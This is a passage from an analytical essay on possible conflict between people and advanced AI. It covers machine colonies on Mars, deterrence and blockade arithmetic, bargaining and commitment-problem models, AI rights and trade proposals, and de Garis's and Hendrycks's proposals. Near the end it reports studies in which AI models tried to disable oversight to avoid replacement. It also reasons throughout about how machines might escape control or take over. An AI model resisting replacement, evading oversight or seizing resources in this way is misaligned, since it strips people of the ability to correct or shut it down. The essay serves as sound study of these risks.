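It's also unclear what human control means. Rehman cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who complains that promises to keep people in the loop are often unclear about whether this covers assessing warning data or recommending targets. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had called for a shared definition, so that the US and China couldn't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Without one, a government could still claim that a person had made the decision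 even if an AI system had concluded that an attack was under way, drawn up the options and left a president six minutes to choose.

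## Does it help if the machines live on another planet?

A war against machines on another planet need not ruin Earth. Hans Moravec thought much of machine industry would leave Earth anyway to escape taxes and rules, and he described how this might happen in *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 interview with him for Wired.

### Moravec's tame and wild machines

Moravec predicted that by around 2040 robots would do every job better than people. Governments would tax the robot-run companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. Laws built into the companies' software would keep them obedient, and law-abiding companies would suppress any that went wrong, by force if necessary. When Platt objected that this only added a second set of rules to repair failures of the first, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable.

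The danger grows when companies move work into space, where minerals and sunlight are plentiful and nobody regulates pollution or safety. A small "seed colony" of robots could build everything it needed from local materials, including more robots. People would control the colony through its parent company. If that company went bankrupt, the colony would become what Moravec called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", with nobody supervising it.

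In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) also considers people who choose to turn themselves into powerful robots. They would have to give up their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth. He calls both these people and the abandoned machines "Exes". He thinks an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten for its materials, so he expects industry in space to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy".

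Earth's main protection would be the obedient companies. Moravec suggests extending the rules that make them police each other so that they also defend the planet. He also expects Exes to behave fairly decently, because they would live for a very long time and would lose partners if they became known for cheating.

Moravec didn't expect this protection to last. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his summary of his book *Robot*, he writes that people could induce tame superintelligences to protect and support them "for a while", but that the future belongs to the wild ones. In the interview, he says the machines in space will eventually want Earth for themselves, and he doubts that humanity would last long. He expects the takeover to be "swift and painless", and thinks the machines would be curious enough about their ancestors to re-create them in simulations. Dewdney (1999), in *We,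 robots?*, interprets all the regulations in *Robot* as ways to get superintelligences off the Earth.

The obedient companies would fail as guards because they improve more slowly than their opponents, and human interceptors might fail for the same reason. Suppose the companies start with 1,000 times the output of the wild machines and double it every two years, while the wild machines double theirs every year. The wild machines would catch up in about 20 years.

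*Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) contrasts Moravec's forecast with Hugo de Garis's. Moravec expected the machines in space to leave Earth alone for some time while their skills matured. De Garis expected people on Earth to pursue the machines' builders into space, forcing the builders to arm themselves as fast as they could. Both forecasts are speculative, but they suggest that what happens in the early years would depend partly on whether people let the machines leave.

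### What the distance to Mars changes

Mars is the easiest planet on which to work out the effects of distance. The figures for it follow from the two planets' orbits.

| | United States to Russia | Earth to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a one-way message | Under a tenth of a second | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Flight time of a weapon | Under 30 minutes | About 8.5 months by the cheapest route |
| Good times to launch | Always | Once every 26 months |

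The cheapest route is only open when the planets are in the right positions. Earth goes around the Sun in 365.25 days and Mars in 687, so Earth gains a full lap on Mars every 780 days:

1 ÷ (1/365.25 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days

Rockets with more fuel could leave at other times or reach Mars faster. *A Shortcut To Mars* (2026), a post on a space enthusiast's blog, reports a study suggesting that a round trip might take less than 12 months instead of nearly three years.

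An attack that takes 8.5 months to arrive gives over 12,000 times as much warning as one that takes half an hour. People could spend weeks checking whether an alarm was false and would have no reason to fire their silo missiles in a hurry. They could also move or hide weapons while the attack was on its way.

A human attack would give the machines the same warning. If they could field a new interceptor design every month, they could field eight before the warheads arrived. Waiting for the next launch window would be worse, because an industry that doubled every year would grow more than fourfold in 26 months.

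The long warning also depends on the weapons being launched from Mars. Machines could place them near Earth years earlier, disguised as cargo ships or scientific probes, and then people might have only minutes of warning. Hostile software sent by radio would arrive in at most 22 minutes. People would therefore have to keep unknown spacecraft far from Earth and be careful about what they downloaded.

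Inspection would be much harder than on Earth. Even when the planets are closest, a Hubble-sized telescope orbiting Earth can't make out anything on Mars smaller than about 15 km. Satellites around Mars could see single vehicles, but they couldn't see into tunnels and the machines could shoot them down. Human inspectors would take months to arrive, so the machines would have plenty of time to hide things.

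Distance would make a threat of retaliation easier to believe, because people wouldn't be ruining their own climate. But retaliation would be slow. If machines attacked just after a launch window closed, people would have to wait 26 months for the next one and then another 8.5 months for their warheads to arrive. In that time, the survivors might change their minds or accept a deal. Alternatively, people could launch early, with warheads they could steer away from Mars, and bargain during the flight.

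### What would nuclear weapons do on Mars?

Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon on Mars, so the effects described here are inferences from physics. Mars has no oceans, so its land area, about 145 million square km, is almost as large as Earth's. Its air pressure is less than 1% of Earth's.

A nuclear blast would be weaker in the thin air of Mars. When a blast wave is much stronger than the surrounding air pressure, its peak pressure is roughly proportional to the energy released divided by the cube of the distance. By this rule, a one-megaton weapon would produce 5 psi out to about 2.5 km, compared with 6.4 km on Earth, and would flatten about 15% as much ground. All the world's usable warheads together would flatten about 68,000 square km, or less than 0.05% of Mars.

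That may still be too high, since the rule assumes that all the energy goes into the blast, and in thin air more of it would escape as heat and radiation. But it could be too low, because Mars has weak winds and only 38% of Earth's gravity, so machines might build light structures that would collapse at a much lower pressure.

Gamma rays and neutrons would travel further than on Earth because there would be less air to stop them. They could damage chips in buildings that the blast left standing. But a few metres of soil would block most of this radiation, and machines might bury their computers anyway to protect them from cosmic rays.

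A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would probably be much weaker on Mars than on Earth. On Earth, gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of the air, and the planet's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces the fast part of the pulse. Mars has no global magnetic field, only patches of magnetised rock with fields much weaker than Earth's. People would therefore lose most of the one nuclear effect that could reach across a continent.

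Soot wouldn't block the sunlight either, since almost nothing burns in air made of carbon dioxide. Explosions could throw up dust, but machines on Mars would already have to cope with dust storms that can cover the whole planet. In 2018, one of these storms cut off sunlight to NASA's Opportunity rover, which never made contact again.

The number of warheads Earth could get to Mars would be another limit. In *Invincible Mars*, a forum user called louis (2022) guesses that Earth would struggle to send more than a few hundred tons, and that a colony could intercept a bomb before it came down. If each warhead weighed half a ton with its heat shield and guidance, 300 tons would be 600 warheads. If all of them arrived and each had a 70% chance of destroying its target, they would destroy about three-quarters of the essential sites in an industry that had 500, but only about 4% in one that had 10,000.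 Nuclear weapons would therefore threaten a young colony much more than an established one.

### Would separation cause a war?

Forrest Landry argues that distance makes war between planets inevitable. Remmelt (2023), in *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, presented his argument, which is about a human colony:

1. Slow communication makes the cultures of the two planets drift apart.
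2. Their technologies drift apart too.
3. Eventually neither planet can tell what weapons of mass destruction the other has developed.
4. Each knows only that the other could destroy it without warning, so one of them strikes first.

Landry expects this to take hundreds or thousands of years. A commenter called Larks replied that messages between Britain and Australia once took months, yet Australians didn't want to attack Britain. People could also travel between planets to study, settle or inspect weapons. Landry answered that technology changed slowly then and neither country could have wiped out the other. Two planets would also lack the shared danger of a nuclear winter.

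Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, questioned each step, suggesting that both planets might already have discovered nearly everything useful by the time Mars was self-sufficient, or that one might be advanced enough to watch the other. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* noted that news of a public invention would reach the other planet within about 22 minutes, and that a spy's report would take only 22 minutes longer to arrive than it would on Earth.

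The first two steps would take much less time with machines. A machine civilization would differ from a human one from the start, and its technology would advance every year. Larks's students and settlers would be little help, since people couldn't blend into machine society and might not understand what they saw there.

The last step is the weakest, because striking first only makes sense if it prevents retaliation. Suppose each side believes there is a 1% chance every year that the other will destroy it. Over 50 years, that adds up to almost 40%. A first strike would look safer than waiting if it had a 10% chance of failing and bringing ruinous retaliation, but not if well-hidden weapons on both sides raised that chance to 90%.

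One LessWrong commenter thought a first strike across space could not succeed because defenders would see the attackers days or months ahead. Another answered that a single ship could release thousands of warheads and decoys from far away, timed to land together. Or it could drop capsules of a deadly virus two days before the warheads, so that people would carry the virus into their shelters.

In *Colder Wars*, Gwern thinks war in space favours the attacker even more than nuclear war on Earth does. Attackers can come from any direction, and the victim may not know whom to blame. An attacker could even push an icy body in the victim's own solar system toward the victim. But Gwern is writing mostly about wars between stars, and there would be fewer suspects if only two planets were inhabited.

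Gwern also gives the case for the defence. Telescopes could spot an approaching fleet from very far away, and a planet could build much larger lasers than a ship could carry. It could bury its defences under hundreds of metres of rock and cool its lasers with an ocean, while a ship has trouble getting rid of heat. Mars has no oceans, but machines there would have plenty of rock to bury their defences under.

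### Spreading out as insurance

Other people see distance as a way to prevent attacks. The Mutual AI Redundant Safeguards (MARS) proposal addresses the fear that a country losing the race to superintelligence might bomb its rival's data centres. Countries would protect their data centres and spread them out, eventually to other planets, until an attack would achieve too little to justify the resources it required. *Information & Energy*, a related essay, argues that moving AI models to Mars would make mutually assured destruction much harder.

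Splice Today's *Dark Prospects Beyond Earth* recounts a similar idea from the Cold War, a US Air Force proposal to put missile silos on the Moon, where they were supposed to survive any Soviet first strike. A rocket takes about three days to reach the Moon, so the United States would have had days of warning if the Soviet Union had fired at the Moon first, and the Moon base would have had days to respond if it had fired at America first. The superpowers instead agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the Moon.

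A hidden human arsenal in deep space could work much the same way against machines. Gwern describes ships that drift silently, listening for a regular signal from home, and retaliate if it stops. They would be far from any attack on Earth, but a broken transmitter could start a war. The ships would also be hard to repair, and machines with an industry in space might be able to find them.

Spreading out would also help machines more than people. A few kilograms of data storage could carry all of a machine civilization's designs to Mars. A human settlement would need air, food and a large population, and probably decades of supplies from Earth. Kenneth Roy, an engineer who favours settling space, expects even established settlements to occasionally need new plants, animals and microbes from Earth. The MARS proposal could make containment harder, because an AI with copies on several planets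 would be very difficult to shut down if it stopped obeying.

### What could a space power send back?

Machines with industry in space could throw asteroids at Earth. An asteroid 300 metres across, with twice the density of water and moving at 20 km a second, carries the energy of about 1,350 megatons of TNT, or about two-thirds of the combined yield of all the world's usable nuclear warheads. A one-kilometre asteroid at the same density and speed would carry about 37 times as much.

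In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned that technology for diverting asteroids would be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. If people can push an asteroid away from Earth, they can also push one towards it. According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, Sagan put the chance of needing the technology in any 50-year period at about 1 in 10,000, and thought misuse was more likely.

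The push can be small if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by 2 cm a second shifts its position by about 6,300 km after ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth. With only a month left, defenders would need a change about 120 times as large. In 2022, NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing its DART spacecraft into it, but Physics World's *Asteroid deflection* calls the mission a first step and says much more work is needed.

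Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* is more sceptical of the danger. A government with nuclear missiles can already destroy a city within half an hour, so it has little reason to spend years steering a rock that might miss. Its enemies might also notice the change in orbit and push the asteroid away.

Machines would have fewer reasons to hold back. They could wait for decades, and if they lived on Mars, an impact that ruined the Earth's harvests would not harm them. Gwern points out that an asteroid could also carry lasers to destroy whatever people sent to deflect it. The defenders would have to defeat the lasers completely before the asteroid hit.

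People might not recognise the attack. An asteroid flattened 2,000 square km of Siberian forest in 1908. *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, in the London Review of Books, suggests that the same impact fifty years later might have been mistaken for an attack and set off a nuclear war. Machines could exploit the opposite mistake by making an attack look like a natural impact.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks expansion into space would make human survival less likely. Roy's review of his book *Dark Skies* (2020) describes his concern that orbit is the ultimate high ground. Weapons there could reach any place on Earth within minutes, so a country with unchallenged control of orbit could dictate to all the others. Deudney would allow satellites that help protect the Earth but ban colonies.

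Roy objects that cruise missiles and torpedoes can deliver nuclear weapons without going through space, so giving up space colonies wouldn't prevent nuclear war. He also suggests doing dangerous research, including on AI, at isolated stations that people could destroy if something escaped. But he accepts that moving asteroids would give people "god-like destructive powers", and he has not settled on who should guard against misuse.

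Roy's first objection is weaker when one side lives in space and the other on Earth. Escaping Earth's gravity takes about five times as much energy per kilogram as escaping that of Mars, and leaving a small asteroid takes almost none. Machines could therefore send weapons towards Earth using much less energy than people would need to send weapons back. People would also have to destroy Roy's isolated stations before a self-sufficient AI could build defences or leave, and it might be able to do so soon.

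### Could people blockade a machine planet?

People might let machines have Mars but shoot down anything that tried to leave. This rule would be simple, and rocket launches are bright and easy to see. People also wouldn't need to understand what the machines were doing on the ground.

A satellite 400 km above Mars can see only about 5% of the surface, so watching all of it would take at least 20 satellites, and probably twice that many to cover the gaps. Stopping launches would be harder than seeing them. The machines could launch 1,000 rockets from one place while only two or three satellites were in range. If each satellite had 100 interceptors, at least 700 rockets would get past.

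The signal delay creates another problem, because a rocket launched from Mars can reach orbit within about ten minutes, while a message to Earth and its reply can take 44 minutes. The decision to fire would therefore have to be made in orbit around Mars, either by a human crew living there for years or by an AI. Using an AI would mean trusting it to keep fighting other AIs, with little chance of stopping it in time if it changed sides.

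A growing machine industry would also make the blockade harder to maintain. Suppose the machines can make ten launches a year at first and the blockade can stop 10,000. If the machines doubled their launches every year, they would exceed that limit in about ten years. If people doubled the size of the blockade every five years, it would hold for about twelve and a half. Better rockets or a ground-based laser that destroyed the satellites could end it sooner. Gwern's arguments for planetary defence would then favour the machines, since they would be defending a planet against people's exposed ships.

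A blockade would also leave the machines free to build factories, dig shelters and design weapons. They might treat it as an act of war, and would have more reason to attack Earth once they broke through.

People would have a much better chance of stopping the machines before they left Earth. The first colony would need rockets, which today leave from a few dozen launch sites that people control. Governments could inspect the cargo and prohibit equipment that could build copies of itself. But they would have to catch every shipment of it, because one might be enough to start a machine civilization.

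## Can a peace last while one side keeps growing stronger?

If people can neither confine nor destroy the machines, they could still offer them a deal, which would spare both sides the losses of a war. But the deal would have to last for years while the machines became better and better placed to break it.

### Why some deal should beat a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight when they could agree on a similar outcome beforehand and avoid the losses of war. In his example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't, each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

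Now suppose people and machines are disputing the land around the desert. The machines would win a war with probability p, and the war would do each side damage equal to some share of the land's value. The machines expect a war to be worth p minus the damage to them, so they would accept any larger share of the land. People expect it to be worth 1 − p minus the damage to people, so they would let the machines have any share smaller than p plus that damage.

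p − machines' costs < machines' share < p + people's costs

If the machines had a 30% chance of winning a war, and they would lose the equivalent of 10% of the land's value by fighting while people would lose 20%, both sides would prefer a deal that gave the machines between 20% and 50% of the land to war. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so nuclear weapons leave more room for a deal by making war more destructive.

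Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, the two sides must know that there is one true chance of winning, even if they disagree about what it is. Second, they must be able to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they nearly always can, since states can pay each other. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Third, neither side can prefer a gamble to a certain outcome worth the same on average. Some machines might not meet this last assumption. A system whose goal required nearly all the planet's metal would gain little from half of it, and might prefer a 50% chance of getting it all.

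### When the two sides misjudge each other

According to Fearon, only two things can keep rational sides from reaching a deal they both prefer to war. Either they have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or they can't trust each other to keep the deal later. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon's model can therefore help identify a fragile peace, but it can't predict when that peace will fail.

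Misjudgement can leave no deal that both sides would accept. In the desert example, suppose people still think the machines have a 30% chance of winning, but the machines think they have 70%. People would give up at most 50% of the land, and the machines would demand at least 60%. Bargaining fails in this way whenever the machines' estimate exceeds people's by more than the combined costs of war, which here are 30 percentage points.

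Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely between people and AI. Test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, and the two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from. People who are used to obedient software might put their own chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to negotiate. Each side would have reasons to bluff, and a side that revealed a secret weapon to prove its strength might help the other side counter that weapon.

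Goldstein's remedies include better tests of militarily useful abilities, more research into how AI systems reach their decisions, war games, and AI systems designed to analyse evidence as people do. These would make misjudgement less likely. But two sides that agree on their chances of winning can still fight if both expect those chances to change soon.

### When the odds are about to change

A deal that both sides prefer to war can fail because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can lead to preventive war, in which a side attacks now because it expects its opponent to be stronger later. Goldstein's examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and, according to some historians, Germany's decision to go to war in 1914, when it feared Russia's growth.

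Fearon points out that an expected shift in power isn't enough to explain a war. The rising side doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, so it should offer concessions. A simple case with two periods shows when even the largest possible concession is too small. The assumptions are as follows:

- The land is worth 1 in each period, and both periods count equally.
- The machines' chance of winning a war is p now and q later, and both sides know this.
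- A war costs people c, once, whenever it happens. The winner keeps the land from then on.
- The machines can't make a binding promise about the later period, and will then offer people no more than they have to.

People can compare war now with waiting:

1. If people fight now, they have a 1 − p chance of holding the land for both periods. War now is worth 2(1 − p) − c.
2. If they wait, the most the machines can offer them in the first period is all the land, worth 1.
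3. In the second period, the machines only have to match what people could get by fighting then, which is (1 − q) − c.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + (1 − q) − c, or 2 − q − c.
5. People prefer war now if 2 − 2p − c > 2 − q − c.
6. The 2 and the c cancel, which leaves q > 2p.

People prefer war now if the machines' chance of winning will more than double. If that chance will rise from 30% to 90%, war now is worth 1.4 − c to people and waiting is worth at most 1.1 − c. If it will rise only to 50%, waiting can be worth up to 1.5 − c, so the machines can offer people enough to keep the peace.

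The cost of war cancels only if people would still be willing to fight in the second period. With a 10% chance of winning, they would give up the land without a fight if war cost more than 0.1, and waiting would then be worth 1. War now would be worth 1.4 − c, so any cost above 0.4 would make waiting better. The prospect of a ruinous war can therefore keep the peace, but people would end up with no land. If they expected the machines to kill them as well, waiting would be worth less than 1, and an early war might again be better.

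A longer future makes the problem worse, because a single early concession has to make up for many later losses. If there are ten periods and the shift in power comes after the first, people prefer war once the machines' chance of winning rises by more than a ninth, from 30% to just over 33%.

Peace is much easier to keep if the machines grow stronger slowly. Over three periods, people would prefer war if the machines' chance of winning one jumped from 30% to 90% after the first period. If it rose to 45% and only then to 90%, people would lose nothing by waiting, because the machines could make a large concession in each of the first two periods. Powell (2006) similarly found that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that political scientists had treated separately. Goldstein worries that AI could produce such shifts, because AI systems sometimes gain abilities suddenly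 and may begin to improve themselves.

Some countries have overtaken others peacefully. The United States passed Britain in industrial output in the late nineteenth century, and Britain gave way in several disputes rather than fight. But the shift took decades, Britain was more worried about Germany, and few British leaders expected an American invasion. A machine industry that doubled every year would leave humans much less time to become confident that the machines wouldn't attack.

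Machines might also find the necessary concessions hard to make. In the example, they have to hand over nearly everything while they are weak, and the land or metal they give up could help people stop their growth. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the territory gains an advantage in the next war. Similarly, machines that accepted an off switch would give up power as part of the deal meant to settle how much power each side had. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI improves, which would address the shift in power itself.

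### Keeping a war small, and giving machines a vote

Even if war broke out, both sides might gain by limiting it. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies often reach that level of confidence without talking, by noticing limits that are obvious to both. Schelling's examples include coastlines and the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. Goldstein calls such limits focal points and fears that many would be missing in a war with AI. If the machines had no civilians, people could not offer to spare machine civilians in return for their own. Treating the other side as it treats you also requires a machine equivalent for each human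 loss.

The desert state would have fewer of these problems, since it would have a border and factories. Goldstein names Antarctica as territory people could grant to AI systems. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. His reason is that democracies have almost never fought each other.

However, all the evidence on democracies comes from human voters, and machines can copy themselves. If each copy had a vote, a company or an AI could win an election by renting computers to run more copies. If all the copies shared one vote, millions of them might feel they had no real say.

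Goldstein limits his analysis to machines with roughly human-level power. If the machines kept growing stronger, they would eventually exceed that level, whatever deal the two sides had made earlier.

### Paying for peace with trade

Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, who also wrote *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, have proposed making peace more valuable instead. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the fact that an AI is legally its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to disable people first, and people who expect that have a reason to act sooner. The table shows the paper's invented payoffs for this situation.

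| | People attack | People leave the machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| Machines attack | 1,000 each | Machines 5,000, people 0 |
| Machines leave people alone | Machines 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking too gives 1,000 instead of nothing. If it doesn't, attacking gives 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

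Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. People could still put the AI to work for them under such a right, but the arrangement would work only if the AI got more than 1,000 by obeying and people kept more than 3,000. That is possible with 5,000 to divide, but not with 3,999. The AI would also suspect that people might cancel the right, since they would have to give something up to keep it.

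One proposal would give AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract banning an all-out attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a trade, such as one in which people provide computing power for an AI to use as it likes and the AI designs a vaccine in return.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. Peace doesn't require either side to be kind or to trust the other's long-term intentions, as long as each expects the trading to continue.

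Trade can also make up for a shift in power. If each period of peace in the two-period case produced gains from trade worth g, the machines could offer people 1 + g at the start. People would then prefer war only if q > 2p + g. If p is 30% and q is 90%, gains worth 30% of the land's value would be enough to keep the peace.

There is some evidence that trade helps keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a study which found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But all of these cases involve people, who can't build replacements for their trading partners.

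The model also depends on how much the two sides care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the two sides could expect 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each of them, and an attack would still be worth more. The same is true if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before. The 5,000 also has to cover everything the winner could ever produce with the captured resources, which could be far more for a fast-growing machine economy.

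Trade can keep the peace only if neither side knows when it will end. If the machines expected people to have nothing left to sell in 2060, they would have no reason not to attack after that. People who foresaw this might attack in 2059, and the machines, expecting that, might attack earlier still. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result holds only when the number of trades has no fixed limit.

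Contracts also need a court that both sides obey. In 1868, the United States signed a treaty that guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980, the US Supreme Court agreed that the government owed compensation, which the Sioux refused because they wanted the land back. The Sioux's property rights depended on what the stronger side's courts decided. If machines became strong enough to ignore human courts, people's rights would likewise depend on what the machines decided.

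### What if the land is worth more than the work?

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still sell their labor even if machines were better at every job, because the machines' time would also be valuable. Suppose that in an hour a machine could either design chips worth $1,000 or clean ten solar panels. Cleaning one panel would cost it $100 in lost design work, so it would gain by paying a person $50 to do it, however slowly the person worked. Economists call this comparative advantage.

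This argument assumes that the machines can't build more machines. If a $30,000 robot (Binder's figure) could clean panels non-stop for three years, it would cost about $1.14 an hour before power and repairs. Machines would have little reason to pay people much more than that for the same work. At that rate, someone working 2,000 hours a year would earn about $2,300.

People also use resources that the machines might want. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area could produce about 175,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth over $5,000 at three cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the panels cost $2,000 a year, the land would be worth more to the machines than the person's work. The machines would still gain from trading with people who kept their land, but they might gain more by taking it.

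In this example, something else would have to close the gap, such as the damage a war would do. The gap might not be very large at first, because machines could put their panels in empty deserts. But if they had covered 1% of the suitable empty land and doubled that area every year, they would run out of such land in less than seven years.

Something similar happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell without a war against them, because tractors and trucks could do the same work without needing pasture or oats.

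Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan would fail if people had nothing to offer. People could sell land and metal, but once the machines had bought what they wanted, they would have no further reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote that people might extend the arrangement with an automatic system that would destroy valuable resources after a machine takeover. The peace would then depend on a threat again. Renting out the land would bring in money for longer than selling it, but only while the machines preferred paying rent to taking over.

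### Machines that still need people

People would be in a much stronger position while machines still depended on human workers, because the workers could strike and the machines could not wipe them out without losing labor they needed. This would protect people even from machines that cared nothing for contracts.

The machines' need for human workers might not protect everyone, though. If they needed ten million, they would have a reason to keep about one person in 800 alive. They might also need the farmers and doctors who supported those workers, but probably not all eight billion people.

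The dependence is also mutual. If machines ran the farms and delivery trucks and had two years of spare parts, while cities had two weeks of food, a strike would hurt people long before it hurt the machines. To keep the advantage, people would need food stocks and some farms and power stations that worked without AI.

Innovation could end this protection suddenly. Suppose machines need people for 100 essential jobs and automate half of the remaining ones every two years. After twelve years, the workers in the last one or two jobs could still bring everything to a halt. Soon afterwards, no such jobs would be left. People's bargaining power would barely change for most of that time and then disappear, and deals are hardest to keep when power shifts that abruptly.

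Human companies would probably do much of this automation, because each job they automated would save them money. No single company would be responsible for removing the last protection. Governments could reserve certain jobs for people, such as running the plants that make chip-making tools. But if the machines could already do those jobs, the protection would depend on the machines obeying the law.

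### What else might restrain the stronger side?

Rivalry among machines could help people survive. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent in the nineteenth century partly because Britain and France both wanted a neutral country between their colonies. If two machine factions feared each other, each might likewise object to the other taking human land. But rivals can also agree to divide a weaker neighbour, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland between 1772 and 1795.

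Machines might also worry about their reputation with each other, as Moravec expected of his wild machines. Or they might expect to face something stronger one day, perhaps their own successors, and want to set an example of sparing the weak. Suppose breaking a deal with people would gain the machines 2% of what they have, but they see a 5% chance that a stronger party will later destroy them for it. The expected loss is 5%, so they should keep the deal. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that the stronger party cared how the machines had treated people, the expected loss would fall to 0.5%, and they would gain by breaking the deal.

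The machines' most direct reason for restraint would be that they cared about people. The number of American horses has recovered to more than six million since 1960, mostly because people enjoy owning and riding them. But horses have no say in their numbers or how they live, and people might survive on similar terms.

The machines would also have to keep their concern for people as they redesigned themselves, and a small chance of losing it in each generation would add up. They might guard against this, because AI systems sometimes try to protect their goals. Salib and Goldstein describe studies in which some AI models tried to disable human oversight mechanisms after learning that systems with different goals would replace them. Such behaviour could help preserve concern for people, though it is dangerous in a system with bad goals.

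Machines that cared even slightly about people might spare them if doing so meant giving up very little. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that could use the rest of the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Machines still confined to the Earth would lose much more, because human land might be a large part of what they could reach.

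A very powerful civilization might have more to lose from the risk that people would build a rival AI than from giving up the sunlight that falls on Earth. If leaving people free created even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be about 2,000 times as large as the loss of that sunlight. Machines that wished people well might still leave them their farms and cities but forbid them to make advanced chips.

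## Is it better to stop the gap from opening?

Deterrence and bargaining both get harder as the machines pull ahead, so people might do better to keep them from pulling ahead at all. People would have to act while they still owned the computers and ran the factories. The conflict would then be mostly among people, over who may build such machines and whether anyone should build them.

### A war over building the machines

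In *The Artilect War*, a short 2008 paper on the theme of his 2005 book, Hugo de Garis predicts that this conflict will become a war. He calls machines vastly more intelligent than people "artilects". Cosmists want to build artilects, but Terrans oppose it because the machines might come to see people as pests. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding parts to their brains, and the Terrans would count them as enemies too.

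De Garis argues that the Terrans would have to strike first, before the artilects existed, because the artilects would easily defeat them. The Terrans would be killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists could follow the same reasoning, so they would arm themselves and hit back.

De Garis argues for this part of the forecast, and his argument resembles the preventive-war condition in the two-period bargaining model. He also gives reasons to doubt that anyone will halt the machines peacefully, such as the size of the future robot industry and the military rivalry between the United States and China. But he asserts without argument that the Terrans would choose mass killing over a treaty, and that a world government they could seize would probably exist by mid-century.

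His prediction of billions of deaths comes from extending a graph of past wars. He gives 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. By those figures, the toll of the largest war rose 50- to 100-fold in about 130 years. A similar rise by the 2070s would mean 2.5 to 10 billion deaths, and the upper figure exceeds the current world population. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become far more destructive.

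De Garis also asks his audiences to vote on whether to build artilects, and they usually split between 40–60 and 60–40. He expects such an even split to make the dispute more bitter. But he notes that most people feel torn, which might make them more willing to compromise.

People have thought before that their chance to stop a rival was running out. In the early nuclear age, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, and neither country started the nuclear war that people feared. These cases don't prove that waiting is always safe, but they are a reason to be suspicious of anyone who is certain that time is running out.

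### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also cites those two cases but proposes a much more limited use of force. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals would be in danger whether the state lost control of its AI or used it against them.

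The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take one year.

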